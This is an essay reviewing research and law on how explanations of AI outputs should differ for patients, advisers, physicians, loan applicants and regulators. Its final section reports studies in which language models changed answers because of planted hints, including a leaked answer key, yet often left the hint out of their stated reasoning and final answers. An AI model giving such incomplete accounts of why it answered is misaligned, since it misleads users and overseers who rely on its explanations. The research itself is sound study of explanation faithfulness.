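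Her conclusion is simpler than the novice's comparison of two percentages, but it takes more knowledge to reach. With ten equally common answers instead of two, guessing would be right only 10% of the time. Both programs would beat guessing, 52.4% would be the better score, and she couldn't simply reverse the answers. A supplier who gives an employed operator only the accuracy leaves out what the operator needs to interpret it, and saying that the program is no better than guessing would be more useful than giving the 52.4% figure.

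### Who wants the detail

People differ in how much they rely on exact detail. Broniatowski discusses three traits that matter:

- *Numeracy* is skill with numbers. More numerate people can make better sense of percentages and fractions, and statistical biases affect their decisions less.
- *Cognitive reflection* is the tendency to override a wrong first intuition. In a well-known test question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who do well on such questions are less affected by whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses.
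- *Need for cognition* is how much a person likes mental effort. People with more of it give more consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same risky choice.

These traits can vary within each of the three audiences. The patient with the app could be an accountant, and the physician could be bad at fractions. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can apply to everyone, but that it may be possible to define a measure for each audience from the skills and traits its members are likely to have.

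The research that Broniatowski reviews suggests that experts working in their own field rely on gist more than novices do. NASA engineers sorted options into "costly" and "costless" when making decisions about launching cargo missions. Expert tennis players tended to justify their actions by the goals of the game, while novices concentrated on the mechanics of their movements. Experienced physicians can choose the right treatment even when their probability estimates are wrong.

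The infectious-disease physician may therefore want less arithmetic than a medical student would. She might still ask for a detail that could change her view of the case, such as whether the system counted the swollen lymph nodes. Developers can act on more details of the mechanism. If a visa system refuses too many people because its training data were unbalanced, the developer can collect better data, but an applicant can do very little with that information.

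Understanding a mechanism doesn't make someone good at conveying its meaning. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 124 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning had to write explanations for a device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They struggled to make the explanations meaningful to the device's users. Experienced developers might do better, but they would still have to know what patients need to decide.

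### Experiments with AI systems

Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) tested whether users experience explainability and interpretability separately. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, they asked people to try software that builds machine-learning models automatically and then rate it. They analysed 39 ratings from each of 43 people and found two groups of ratings that went together. One group was about whether the results made sense, and the other was about whether users could see how the system made its predictions. The correlation between the two groups was only 0.33, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

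People with more numeracy and cognitive reflection found the results easier to interpret, but no trait predicted whether they could explain how the system worked. Need for cognition unexpectedly grouped with traits such as extraversion, which did not predict interpretability. The pilot was small, and one rating, about explaining the reasoning behind the predictions, fell under both interpretability and explainability.

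*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 205 online workers, who judged whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. They used Information Tracer, a tool that shows how a link spread on social media. Everyone received a tutorial on how the tool calculates its figures, including the breakout score, which measures how many platforms a link has spread to. A randomly chosen group also read a page called "The Bottom Line", which explained that most links score 1 or lower and that a high score may be a sign of a campaign, because posting on more platforms reaches more people.

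Each participant rated one of three links on a seven-point scale. These were the differences between the average ratings:

| Links compared | Tutorial on mechanics only | With "The Bottom Line" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly coordinated and not coordinated | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Possibly coordinated and not coordinated | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Clearly coordinated and possibly coordinated | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |

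The extra page roughly doubled how well people distinguished links with signs of coordination from the link without any, but it didn't help them distinguish a clear case from an ambiguous one. That fits the idea that people think in terms of "some" and "none", but a moderator deciding which links to remove would need the finer distinction.

The experiment is weaker evidence for gist itself. The tutorial on mechanics didn't explain how to judge a link, so the other group received additional information as well as a simpler message. Just learning what a high score indicated may have helped them. The "correct" answers also came from the tool's own figures rather than from independent knowledge of who had spread the links.

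The ratings of interpretability and explainability were also much less distinct than in the pilot, with a correlation of 0.74. Numeracy still predicted only interpretability. The extra page improved people's judgements without clearly raising their ratings of either quality, so asking people whether they understand a system may be a poor way of finding out. The same concern applies to *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood technical charts about AI models. The increase was about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and trust rose too. These ratings can't establish whether people understood the charts better.

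Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared gist and verbatim more fairly. In their main experiment, 54 people chose between two options after spending points to reveal facts about them one at a time. A language model summarised each participant's own notes, as a gist in one group and with the details kept in another, while a third group had no assistant. Both kinds of summary led to more accurate choices than no summary. Gist had an advantage when important facts appeared in a random order, but on average neither kind was better, even though people with gist summaries were more confident. The assistant summarised evidence and made no recommendation, so the experiment didn't test whether gist helps people notice that an AI system is wrong.

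### Rival theories

In dual-process theories, people first make a fast, intuitive judgement and may then correct it with slower analysis. Researchers in this tradition often treat intuition as a source of error, whereas fuzzy-trace theorists regard an expert's intuition as an advanced form of thinking.

Two studies of antibiotic prescribing use the dual-process account. In *Primary care clinician antibiotic prescribing decisions in consultations for children with RTIs*, an interview study about respiratory tract infections, clinicians quickly identified obviously serious or minor cases and then checked their judgement more deliberately. *What rationale do GPs use to choose a particular antibiotic* describes doctors who immediately think of a drug for a familiar infection and then check whether it is unsafe for the patient. Neither study rules out fuzzy-trace theory, because "obviously minor"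 is also a gist. The theories lead to different designs, though an employer could use both. A dual-process theorist might make the telephone adviser stop and check a recommendation before passing it on, while a fuzzy-trace theorist might reword the screen so that her first impression is more likely to be right.

Stating the meaning may instead help only because it reduces mental effort. Hibbard and Peters gave this explanation in 2003 when they found that highlighting the meaning of information helped less numerate people. In the Information Tracer experiment, however, people who received the meaning had more to read and still made better judgements, which is hard to explain by reduced effort alone.

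Other researchers, including Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, think an explanation is essentially a causal story. Broniatowski accepts that causal stories help people understand mechanisms, but argues that people still have to interpret them before they can decide. Jurors, for example, may build a story about what happened and then match it to a possible verdict. Broniatowski considers fuzzy-trace theory simpler and better at predicting decisions than its main rivals. However, he collaborates with Reyna, and much of the evidence he cites comes from researchers who already use the theory.

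### From medical risks to AI outputs

Much of that evidence concerns medical and other risky decisions. In one study that Gleaves and Broniatowski cite, pictures that conveyed the gist of a drug's risks and benefits made patients more willing to take it, especially patients with low numeracy, though that doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions. Findings like this probably apply to a patient reading a probability from an AI system, since a percentage is no easier to understand on a screen than in a leaflet.

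Readers of an AI output, unlike most readers of a leaflet, may also need to work out whether it is a mistake, and a gist can leave out the detail that would reveal one. A physician told only "This is almost certainly a virus" wouldn't learn that someone forgot to enter the swollen lymph nodes. A gist is therefore more useful to someone who has to act on an output than to someone who has to check it.

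A study of emergency-room prescribing could test some of this directly. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a slide presentation by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, described a plan to recruit medical students, residents and senior physicians. Some participants would see no model. The rest would see either a logistic regression or a decision tree, with a verbatim explanation, a gist written from a computer scientist's perspective or one written from a clinician's. Everyone would then decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to eight hypothetical patients.

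The researchers had not yet run a pilot, so the presentation contained only predictions. They expected experienced physicians to rely on gist and be less influenced by the model, and people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes some related evidence from a different task, in which wrong explanations from a language model made laypeople's diagnoses less accurate but not physicians'.

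Broniatowski and colleagues also planned to use agreement with the model as a sign that people found it interpretable and explainable. This conflicts with their prediction that experts who rely on gist will follow the model less. A physician who understands a system well should agree with it more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The planned scenarios vary the model's recommendation independently of the clinical guideline's, so the researchers could count agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately.

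## The argument that the acceptable standard depends on the audience

A patient deciding whether to ask for antibiotics and a physician checking the recommendation for mistakes need different accounts of it. Many writers on explainable AI conclude that no single standard can settle when an explanation is good enough. Their reasoning amounts to this:

1. An explanation is good enough when it lets its recipient do what they need it for.
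2. Recipients differ in their purpose, background knowledge, available time, power to act and accountability.
3. No single explanation can serve all of them at once.
4. Therefore the acceptable standard of explanation differs between audiences.

### Judging an explanation by its use

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) turns the first premise into a measurement of how much an explanation could improve someone's decisions beyond what they would manage without it. The paper reanalyses two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. Explanations helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews, but when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most explanations added almost nothing useful to what people could work out for themselves. So an explanation can be accurate and clear but useless to someone who already knows what it contains.

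The premise is plausible only if the purpose is the recipient's own. A company might want patients to feel reassured and keep using its app, and a comforting falsehood could achieve that, but it wouldn't help a patient decide what to do about a sore throat. The purpose also needn't be a decision about the output itself, since someone refused a loan may want to challenge the refusal.

### How audiences differ

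Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide people into six roles according to what they have to do with a system. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches these roles to four questions, which he takes from David Marr's work on explaining the mind:

- *What* does the system do? The answer describes which outputs it produces from which inputs.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer relates the inputs and outputs to things in the world, such as a person's income and their ability to repay a loan.
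- *How* does it do it? The answer describes the steps in between.
- *Where* does it do it? The answer identifies the hardware that carries out those steps.

Both papers use the example of a bank that assesses loan applications with AI:

| Role | At the bank | Purpose | Zednik's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Developers | Improve the system | How? Where? |
| Operator | Staff who enter applications and receive the results | Enter the right data and pass on useful information | What? |
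| Executor | Staff who decide on loans | Make good decisions | Why? |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Understand, challenge or change the decision | Why? |
| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the system | Control how others use their data | Why? |
| Examiner | Regulators | Check that the system is safe and lawful | Why? |

A bank teller needs to know which format the system expects for a date of birth. The person who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. Neither needs to know how the system calculated that output. Zednik concludes that for most roles, a good explanation refers to things in the world rather than to the system's internal workings. This resembles Broniatowski's distinction between mechanism and meaning, but Zednik bases it on people's jobs instead of their psychology. His matching of explanations to roles is probably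 too simple for examiners, who, according to Tomsett and colleagues, also need information about a system's internal workings.

Recipients of an explanation may have the same purpose but know different things. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) imagine a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but "character" could mean many things. They used a sample of 1,440 people to develop questionnaires that measure how well a particular audience thinks it understands each input. A developer could use the results to choose inputs that the audience will recognise, although people sometimes think they understand a word when they don't.

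Phillips and colleagues illustrate the importance of time with an alert from the US National Weather Service: "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" "Tornado Warning" is the explanation and "Take Action!" is the instruction. The alert leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score badly on a measure of explanation accuracy. But a wide audience has to understand it and act at once. An engineer debugging a system, by contrast, can spend hours on a long report full of technical terms. Phillips and colleagues note that even in an emergency, more information may help when people ignore alerts because of earlier false alarms.

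Power and accountability also affect what information someone can use. If the three recipients learn that nobody entered the patient's swollen lymph nodes, the patient can correct the entry, the telephone adviser can send the caller to a doctor, and the physician can examine the patient's neck and prescribe. The physician may have to defend her decision afterwards, while the adviser mostly has to show that she followed her instructions. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews in which intensive-care and emergency clinicians wanted to be able to justify model-influenced decisions to patients and colleagues.

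### One explanation for everyone

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, compared five kinds of explanation for a bank's fraud detector, which checks about 4.2 million card payments a day and can block them automatically. They scored each kind from 1 to 5 for three audiences. These are the scores before they adjusted them for the bank's circumstances:

| Kind of explanation | Compliance officers | Users | Developers |
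|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (each input's share of the credit) | 3.4 | 3.0 | **4.7** |
| LIME (a simple model fitted around one case) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.4 | **5.0** | 3.5 |
| Rules that approximate the whole model | **5.0** | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Similar past payments | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Because each audience has a different best option, Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactuals for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, and a weekly set of rules for auditors. They calculated the scores from their own ratings, which they based mostly on earlier research, so the table contains informed opinion rather than the results of a test on people.

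The third premise still applies if a bank puts everything into one document, with the simplest explanation at the top. The document would contain several explanations, because the customer's part would have to serve a different purpose from the auditor's. The bank might also have reasons not to give everyone the whole document. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well.

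Under the first premise, every explanation must work for the person receiving it. That standard is the same for everyone, but what an explanation needs in order to meet it varies with the audience. The argument therefore supports separate requirements for patients, advisers and physicians, but it does not justify caring less about whether the patient's explanation works.

### Differences within a group

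People in the same group may differ from each other more than the groups do. The "users" in the fraud example include analysts who review suspicious payments and customer service agents who have to tell a caller why the bank blocked their card. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can't fully represent both.

Suresh and colleagues describe people by three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from their own lives. Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. They think roles are the wrong starting point because a label such as "consumer" can cover both doctors and patients, and they reject a single scale from novice to expert because it leaves out what people learn from experience. For example, a patient who has had bacterial tonsillitis four times may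 have no formal medical knowledge, but she could well notice something that the antibiotic system has missed.

Many needs cut across groups, so people's needs can be listed separately from their knowledge. The people who live with a model's errors may spot them more quickly than its developers, although researchers usually treat finding errors as the developers' job. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects.

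Zednik accepts that people in the same role differ in training and preferences, but leaves those differences aside. That is defensible for some requirements. Telephone advisers differ in numeracy, but they all have the same instructions and the same few minutes per call, and none has the authority to prescribe. An employer can set the requirements that follow from the job for all advisers, then adapt the wording and arithmetic to individuals. Developers also have to write most explanations before they know who will read them. The scheme from Suresh and colleagues has three kinds of knowledge in three contexts, plus seven objectives, so it would be unwieldy as a set of separate standards. It is more useful for checking whether a group is too mixed for a single standard.

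### One person in several roles

One person can also hold several roles. In the classification by Tomsett and colleagues, someone who plans a drive with a phone app is the operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and so is the patient with the antibiotic app. When a doctor uses an AI system to advise a patient, it isn't clear which of them is the executor. Tomsett and colleagues debated this among themselves, because the doctor decides which treatments to offer but the patient ultimately decides whether to have one.

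Suppose the infectious-disease physician gets a sore throat and a fever and opens the app at home. She could follow the full calculation, but as a patient she wants to know what to do. The natural answer is to base the requirements on the task. She is making a patient's decision, so the app should give her everything it gives other patients and let her open the details if she wants them.

Someone who holds two roles can be given the explanations that both roles require, unless the requirements conflict. If a fraud analyst's own card is blocked, she may be entitled as an analyst to see the detector's signals, while the bank would hide some of them from her as a customer. The bank then needs a rule about conflicts of interest, which a theory of explanation can't provide.

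### Less detail and lower duties

Another worry is that if lay people are given less detail, they may come to be treated as entitled to less. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a system's owners ultimately decide how much to disclose to each role, and suggest that owners could restrict some information to protect intellectual property. An owner with something to hide could easily claim that the restriction spares people confusing details.

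Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, warn that explanations can create inequalities in who understands a system and can obscure who is accountable for it. They classify patients and customers as having little technical or subject knowledge, but list contesting decisions among these groups' goals. A bank might respond to its customers' limited knowledge with a friendly sentence and ignore their goal of contesting decisions.

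The argument from purpose doesn't justify vague explanations, because someone who wants to contest a decision can't use them. A lay person sometimes needs a more accurate explanation than an expert does. A developer can work with a rough approximation because she can run more tests, but a loan applicant who relies on one might spend a year paying off the wrong debt. Lay people may also need kinds of information that developers don't. Suresh and colleagues would consider an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out relevant social history, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

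This reply shows that the bank would be misusing the argument, but a bank that decides for itself what applicants "need" can still define it narrowly. That is a good reason for someone other than the system's owner to set the requirements for lay people.

### Simple explanations that are false

Google (2020), commenting on a draft of NIST's four principles, pointed out that the principles can conflict. Its example was the language model GPT-3. A literal account of how the model's 175 billion parameters interacted to produce an answer would be incomprehensible. Just reading the parameters aloud, at one per second, would take more than 5,500 years. Google argued that meaningful explanations often require simplification, generalisation or analogies, which might not satisfy a literal reading of the explanation accuracy principle. If that is right, a separate standard for lay people could in effect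 permit telling them things that aren't true.

But an explanation can leave things out without being false. Zednik points out that we can legitimately explain a person's behaviour by either neurons or beliefs. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) adds that everyday explanations usually answer the question "why this rather than that?", so they only need to include what made the difference. Suppose a patient asks why the antibiotic system recommended antibiotics for her brother but not for her, when both had a fever, a cough and a runny nose. The answer "He also had pus on his tonsils and swollen glands in his neck" is short, easy to understand and true.

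That reply depends on someone knowing the full account. When the neuroscientist in Phillips and colleagues' comparison simplifies a finding for her parents, she can check the simple version against what she knows. GPT-3's developers don't know why the model gave its answer, so they can't check a simple explanation in the same way. The explanation is a hypothesis about how the model works and may be wrong.

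*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) criticises researchers for calling simple approximations "explanations" without properly testing them or establishing which cases they hold for. An approximation can still be honest if its developer has done that work. For example, "This rule gives the same answer as the system for 95 out of 100 adults" can be true even though the rule is imperfect. Google's objection is therefore weak against leaving out details but strong against using untested approximations.

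### What may vary and what may not

A developer can change the style of an explanation for each audience without making it less honest. Phillips and colleagues list detail, format and the degree of interaction as elements of style, and vocabulary and timing belong with them. The antibiotic system might vary them like this:

| | Patient | Telephone adviser | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | The advice and what to do next | The advice and whether the case is within the written limits | Each symptom's contribution |
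| Vocabulary | "Glands in your neck" | The terms in her instructions | "Anterior cervical lymph nodes" |
| Format | A few sentences | A coloured banner | A table |
| Timing | With the advice, and available afterwards | Within seconds, during the call | Before her clinic adopts the system, and on request |
| Interaction | Can ask a follow-up question | Can transfer the caller to a doctor | Can change a symptom and see the new result |

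Truthfulness and disclosure of knowledge limits could also belong to a minimum standard for every audience. Truthfulness means that any reason the system gives must have contributed to the output. Disclosure of knowledge limits lets people find out when not to rely on the system. Phillips and colleagues report a similar view from Gilpin and colleagues, who allow a trade-off between completeness and interpretability as long as it doesn't obscure a system's key limitations.

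The best argument for this minimum comes from the first premise. A false reason defeats nearly every purpose in the table of roles, including repairing the system, auditing it and challenging its decision. Lay people are also the least able to notice a false reason, and asking them which explanation they prefer won't reveal it. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations in similar terms. They showed 166 people these explanations alongside others that highlighted the words with the most influence on the detector. People preferred the written explanations on all six measures, including trust. But the researchers didn't measure whether the written explanations were faithful to the detector, and they warn that relying only on preferences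 could reward "fluent but unfounded stories". They recommend testing how well an explanation fits both the model and the evidence in the world.

There are several arguments against a common minimum. Google objected to applying all four NIST principles to every system, since someone who dislikes a film recommendation can scroll past it. A minimum can allow for this if its demand for truthfulness covers only the explanations a system gives. The tornado warning is harder to accommodate because it includes no information about how often such warnings are wrong. The Weather Service could publish that information separately, so the minimum should let people learn a system's limits at another time instead of requiring every message to state them.

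The need for secrecy is a more serious difficulty. If a bank published which kinds of fraud its detector tends to miss, thieves could use the information. The bank could give the details to its analysts and regulator, and tell customers only that it sometimes blocks genuine payments and how to get one released. It would have no comparable excuse for inventing a reason why it blocked a particular card. Within the minimum standard, the requirement to be truthful is therefore firmer than the requirement to disclose limits, which has to allow some differences between audiences.

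Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, proposes keeping a record of the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. An auditor could use the record to check the one sentence given to the patient against the calculation it came from.

### When simplified advice becomes misleading

The minimum standard still needs a way to tell a fair simplification from a misleading one. Phillips and colleagues quote Weller's view that a faithful explanation doesn't hide "important details", but this doesn't settle which details are important. A workable test is whether the recipient would act differently if they knew and understood what the explanation leaves out.

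Telling the patient with a 9% chance of a bacterial illness that "antibiotics would almost certainly not help" omits the figure, but most patients who knew it would still not take antibiotics. However, they may later have to decide whether to follow up. Broniatowski notes that an expert physician might tell the patient to do so if the symptoms don't clear, because the illness could be bacterial after all.

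In an invented example, 9 of 100 patients like this one have a bacterial illness and 91 have a virus. After ten days, 6 of the 9 and 9 of the 91 are still ill, so the chance of a bacterial illness among those still ill is 6 in 15, or 40%, up from 9% at the start. Someone who read only "You have a virus" has no reason to go back to a doctor. Adding "See a doctor if you aren't better in ten days" gives them a reason without mentioning a probability.

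A true reason can also mislead. "The system advises against antibiotics because you have a cough" is accurate but incomplete. The patient's cough did lower the score, but she may think that she would need antibiotics if the cough went away. Without the cough, the score would be −1.3 and the probability about 21%, still far below the 50% cut-off. Zhong argues more generally that recipients interpret an explanation through their own mental models, so whether they have understood it is an empirical question. The developers would have to show patients the sentence and ask what they think it means.

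Knowledge limits are easier to explain. If the developers built the system from adult cases, they can include the warning "This advice is for adults only." A parent with a sick toddler would act differently after reading it.

The test gives different results for different people. A patient with a weakened immune system might reasonably want treatment at 9%, so the app should ask about immune problems or tell patients who have them to see a doctor. The physician needs the list of symptoms the system used, because a missing entry might change her decision, but most patients don't need the list.

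## What general users need, and how explanations can mislead them

A general user may need an explanation for four tasks. The patient with the antibiotic app has to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan may want to contest the decision or find out what to change before applying again.

In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked 32 laypeople which kinds of explanation they would want when buying a house, using a self-driving car, checking their risk of diabetes or preparing for an exam. Participants wanted to know how well a system performed before trusting it. Those who agreed with an output often saw no need for an explanation, while those who disagreed wanted one to check the decision. When participants wanted to improve a result, they wanted to hear about things they could control. They found if-then rules easy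 to follow but struggled with decision trees, which specialists can read directly.

Lay people also ask questions that an explanation of the output would not answer. Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt (2024), in *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*, held focus groups with 26 people about three fictitious apps for investment advice, mushroom identification and music selection. For the investment and mushroom apps, participants wanted to know who had made them, what data they used and whether an independent body had certified them. One wondered whether the mushroom app came from "Mr. Muller from next door" or from a German mushroom research society. Hardly anyone asked such questions about the music app, where a mistake does little harm and people can judge the results themselves. The questions seem sensible, because someone who can't check an app's reasons can at least check who made it.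 But half the participants were students, and Werz and colleagues warn that what people say they want from a system may not match how they use it.

### Counterfactuals in use

A counterfactual explanation is often the most useful kind for someone who wants a different result next time. For example, a lender might give applicants one point for every $1,000 of income, deduct two for every $1,000 of debt, add three for each full year since they first borrowed, and lend to anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns $42,000, owes $8,000 and first borrowed two years ago would get 42 − 16 + 6 = 32 points, so the lender would refuse her.

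The lender could write, "We have your debts as $8,000. If they had been $4,000, we would have approved your application." This tells the applicant what to do without revealing the points system. If she owes only $4,000, it also shows her that the lender has the wrong figure.

However, other counterfactuals are equally true:

| Change | New score | Could she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debts fall by $4,000 | 40 | Yes, if she has savings |
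| Income rises by $8,000 | 40 | Probably not soon |
| Debts fall by $2,500 and she waits a year | 40 | Yes, more slowly |
| She first borrowed three years earlier | 41 | No |

Developers usually look for the counterfactual closest to the real case. But "closest" depends on how they compare a dollar of debt with a year of borrowing, and the smallest change in the numbers may be the hardest for the applicant to make. Participants in the study by Jin and colleagues wanted to choose which inputs could change and by how much. A lender could allow this by offering several counterfactuals and letting the applicant rule out the impossible ones.

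A counterfactual is less useful to someone who wants to contest a decision. If the lender also deducted points for the applicant's postcode, it could still give her a true counterfactual about her debts without mentioning the postcode. A counterfactual can also go out of date. If the lender changes its points system while she is paying off the $4,000, it may refuse her again.

### Two legal minimums

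In the United States, a lender's duty to give its principal reasons comes from section 1002.9 of Regulation B. The wording reproduced on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, requires specific reasons, so a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't score highly enough. "You scored 32 and needed 40" would therefore be insufficient, whereas "the amount of your debts" at least names a reason. The lender doesn't have to say how much lower the debts would need to be.

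US lenders already have a duty to explain why they refuse credit. Under sample forms from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender can either send its reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to request them. The duty can also arise before a formal application. Under the CFPB's text, a lender that tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has already denied credit.

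The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) sets the European Union's minimum standard for explanations. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, says systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the refused applicant would have a good claim to an explanation.

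It is less clear when she could first make that claim. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the summer of 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says this moved the date for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. But another firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, says that the Act's general date hasn't changed and that only some obligations and categories of system have moved. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which summarizes the original proposal, says the delay applies to Chapter III of the Act, which doesn't contain Article 86. On a literal reading, then, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in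 Chapter III. A bank would be wise to assume that applicants already have the right, but an applicant can't be sure of it before December 2027.

Neither law helps the patient with the antibiotic app much, because both cover decisions that an organisation makes about a person, and she makes her own decision after receiving advice.

### Showing people the whole model

If the lender published its points system, the applicant could work out every counterfactual for herself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model also helps people notice when it is wrong, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

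In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York. The model was a linear regression, which works much like the points system. One group saw a two-input version with its coefficients, $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Another group saw an eight-input version with all its coefficients. Two more groups saw the same versions without coefficients, and a fifth had no model. For ordinary apartments, both versions made the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

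People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without coefficients, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate much too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

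The later experiments suggest why:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible coefficients hamper correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The coefficients probably distracted people from the strange apartment. Phillips and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people can find a less transparent model easier to predict. This is true of the eight-input model, which people predicted worst when they could see its coefficients. But the two-input model with visible coefficients was the easiest of all to predict.

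A simple, visible model may therefore help an applicant who wants to know what would change her score, but the patient would probably benefit more from a warning that her case is unusual. The experiments covered only one task, and while most people know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms, few patients would notice an equally strange combination of symptoms.

### Explanations in words

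Verbal explanations can mislead people too, even when they come from a human expert. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how jurors understand forensic scientists. They counted an explanation as meaningful if jurors reached the conclusion the scientist intended and agreed with each other about what it was. Jackson and colleagues, whose work the review cites, found that most types of explanation the scientists gave were misleading or easily confused. Attempts to improve these explanations have had inconsistent results. The patient with the app reads the explanation alone, without hearing anyone question it as lawyers question a scientist in court.

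Someone can also understand every sentence of an explanation and still misjudge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, mostly on subjects they had no expertise in.

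To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers picked one of each at random and checked how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

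In further experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest were a single line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Participants scored 0.54 at this with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single line, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

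Wording helped more than length. When the researchers kept only the judgements where phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers they then chose were no better, presumably because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Recognising doubt can still be useful, since a patient who doubts an answer can call a doctor. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think that length has stopped impressing readers.

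### Reasons from a chatbot

For most people, the usual explanation of an AI output is now whatever a chatbot writes alongside its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked people whether they regarded ChatGPT's responses as explanations, and separately whether the responses described how ChatGPT had arrived at its answer. The two questions differ because a response can explain a subject well without describing how the chatbot produced it.

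In tests with planted hints in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* extended the test in 2026 to 12 models with publicly available weights and found higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. Over the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the average was 69.7%. It depended heavily on the hint:

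| What the hint told the model | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often most resemble ordinary conversation. A patient might tell a chatbot what her doctor thinks, or remind it of what it told her last week.

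The figures also depend on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the newer one, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the standard for what counted as acknowledging them was looser. These figures apply to the reasoning that models write before they answer, which many users never read. A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of this reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Lie to Me* interprets the gap as suppression. That may be too strong, since the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer often won't find out about the hint.

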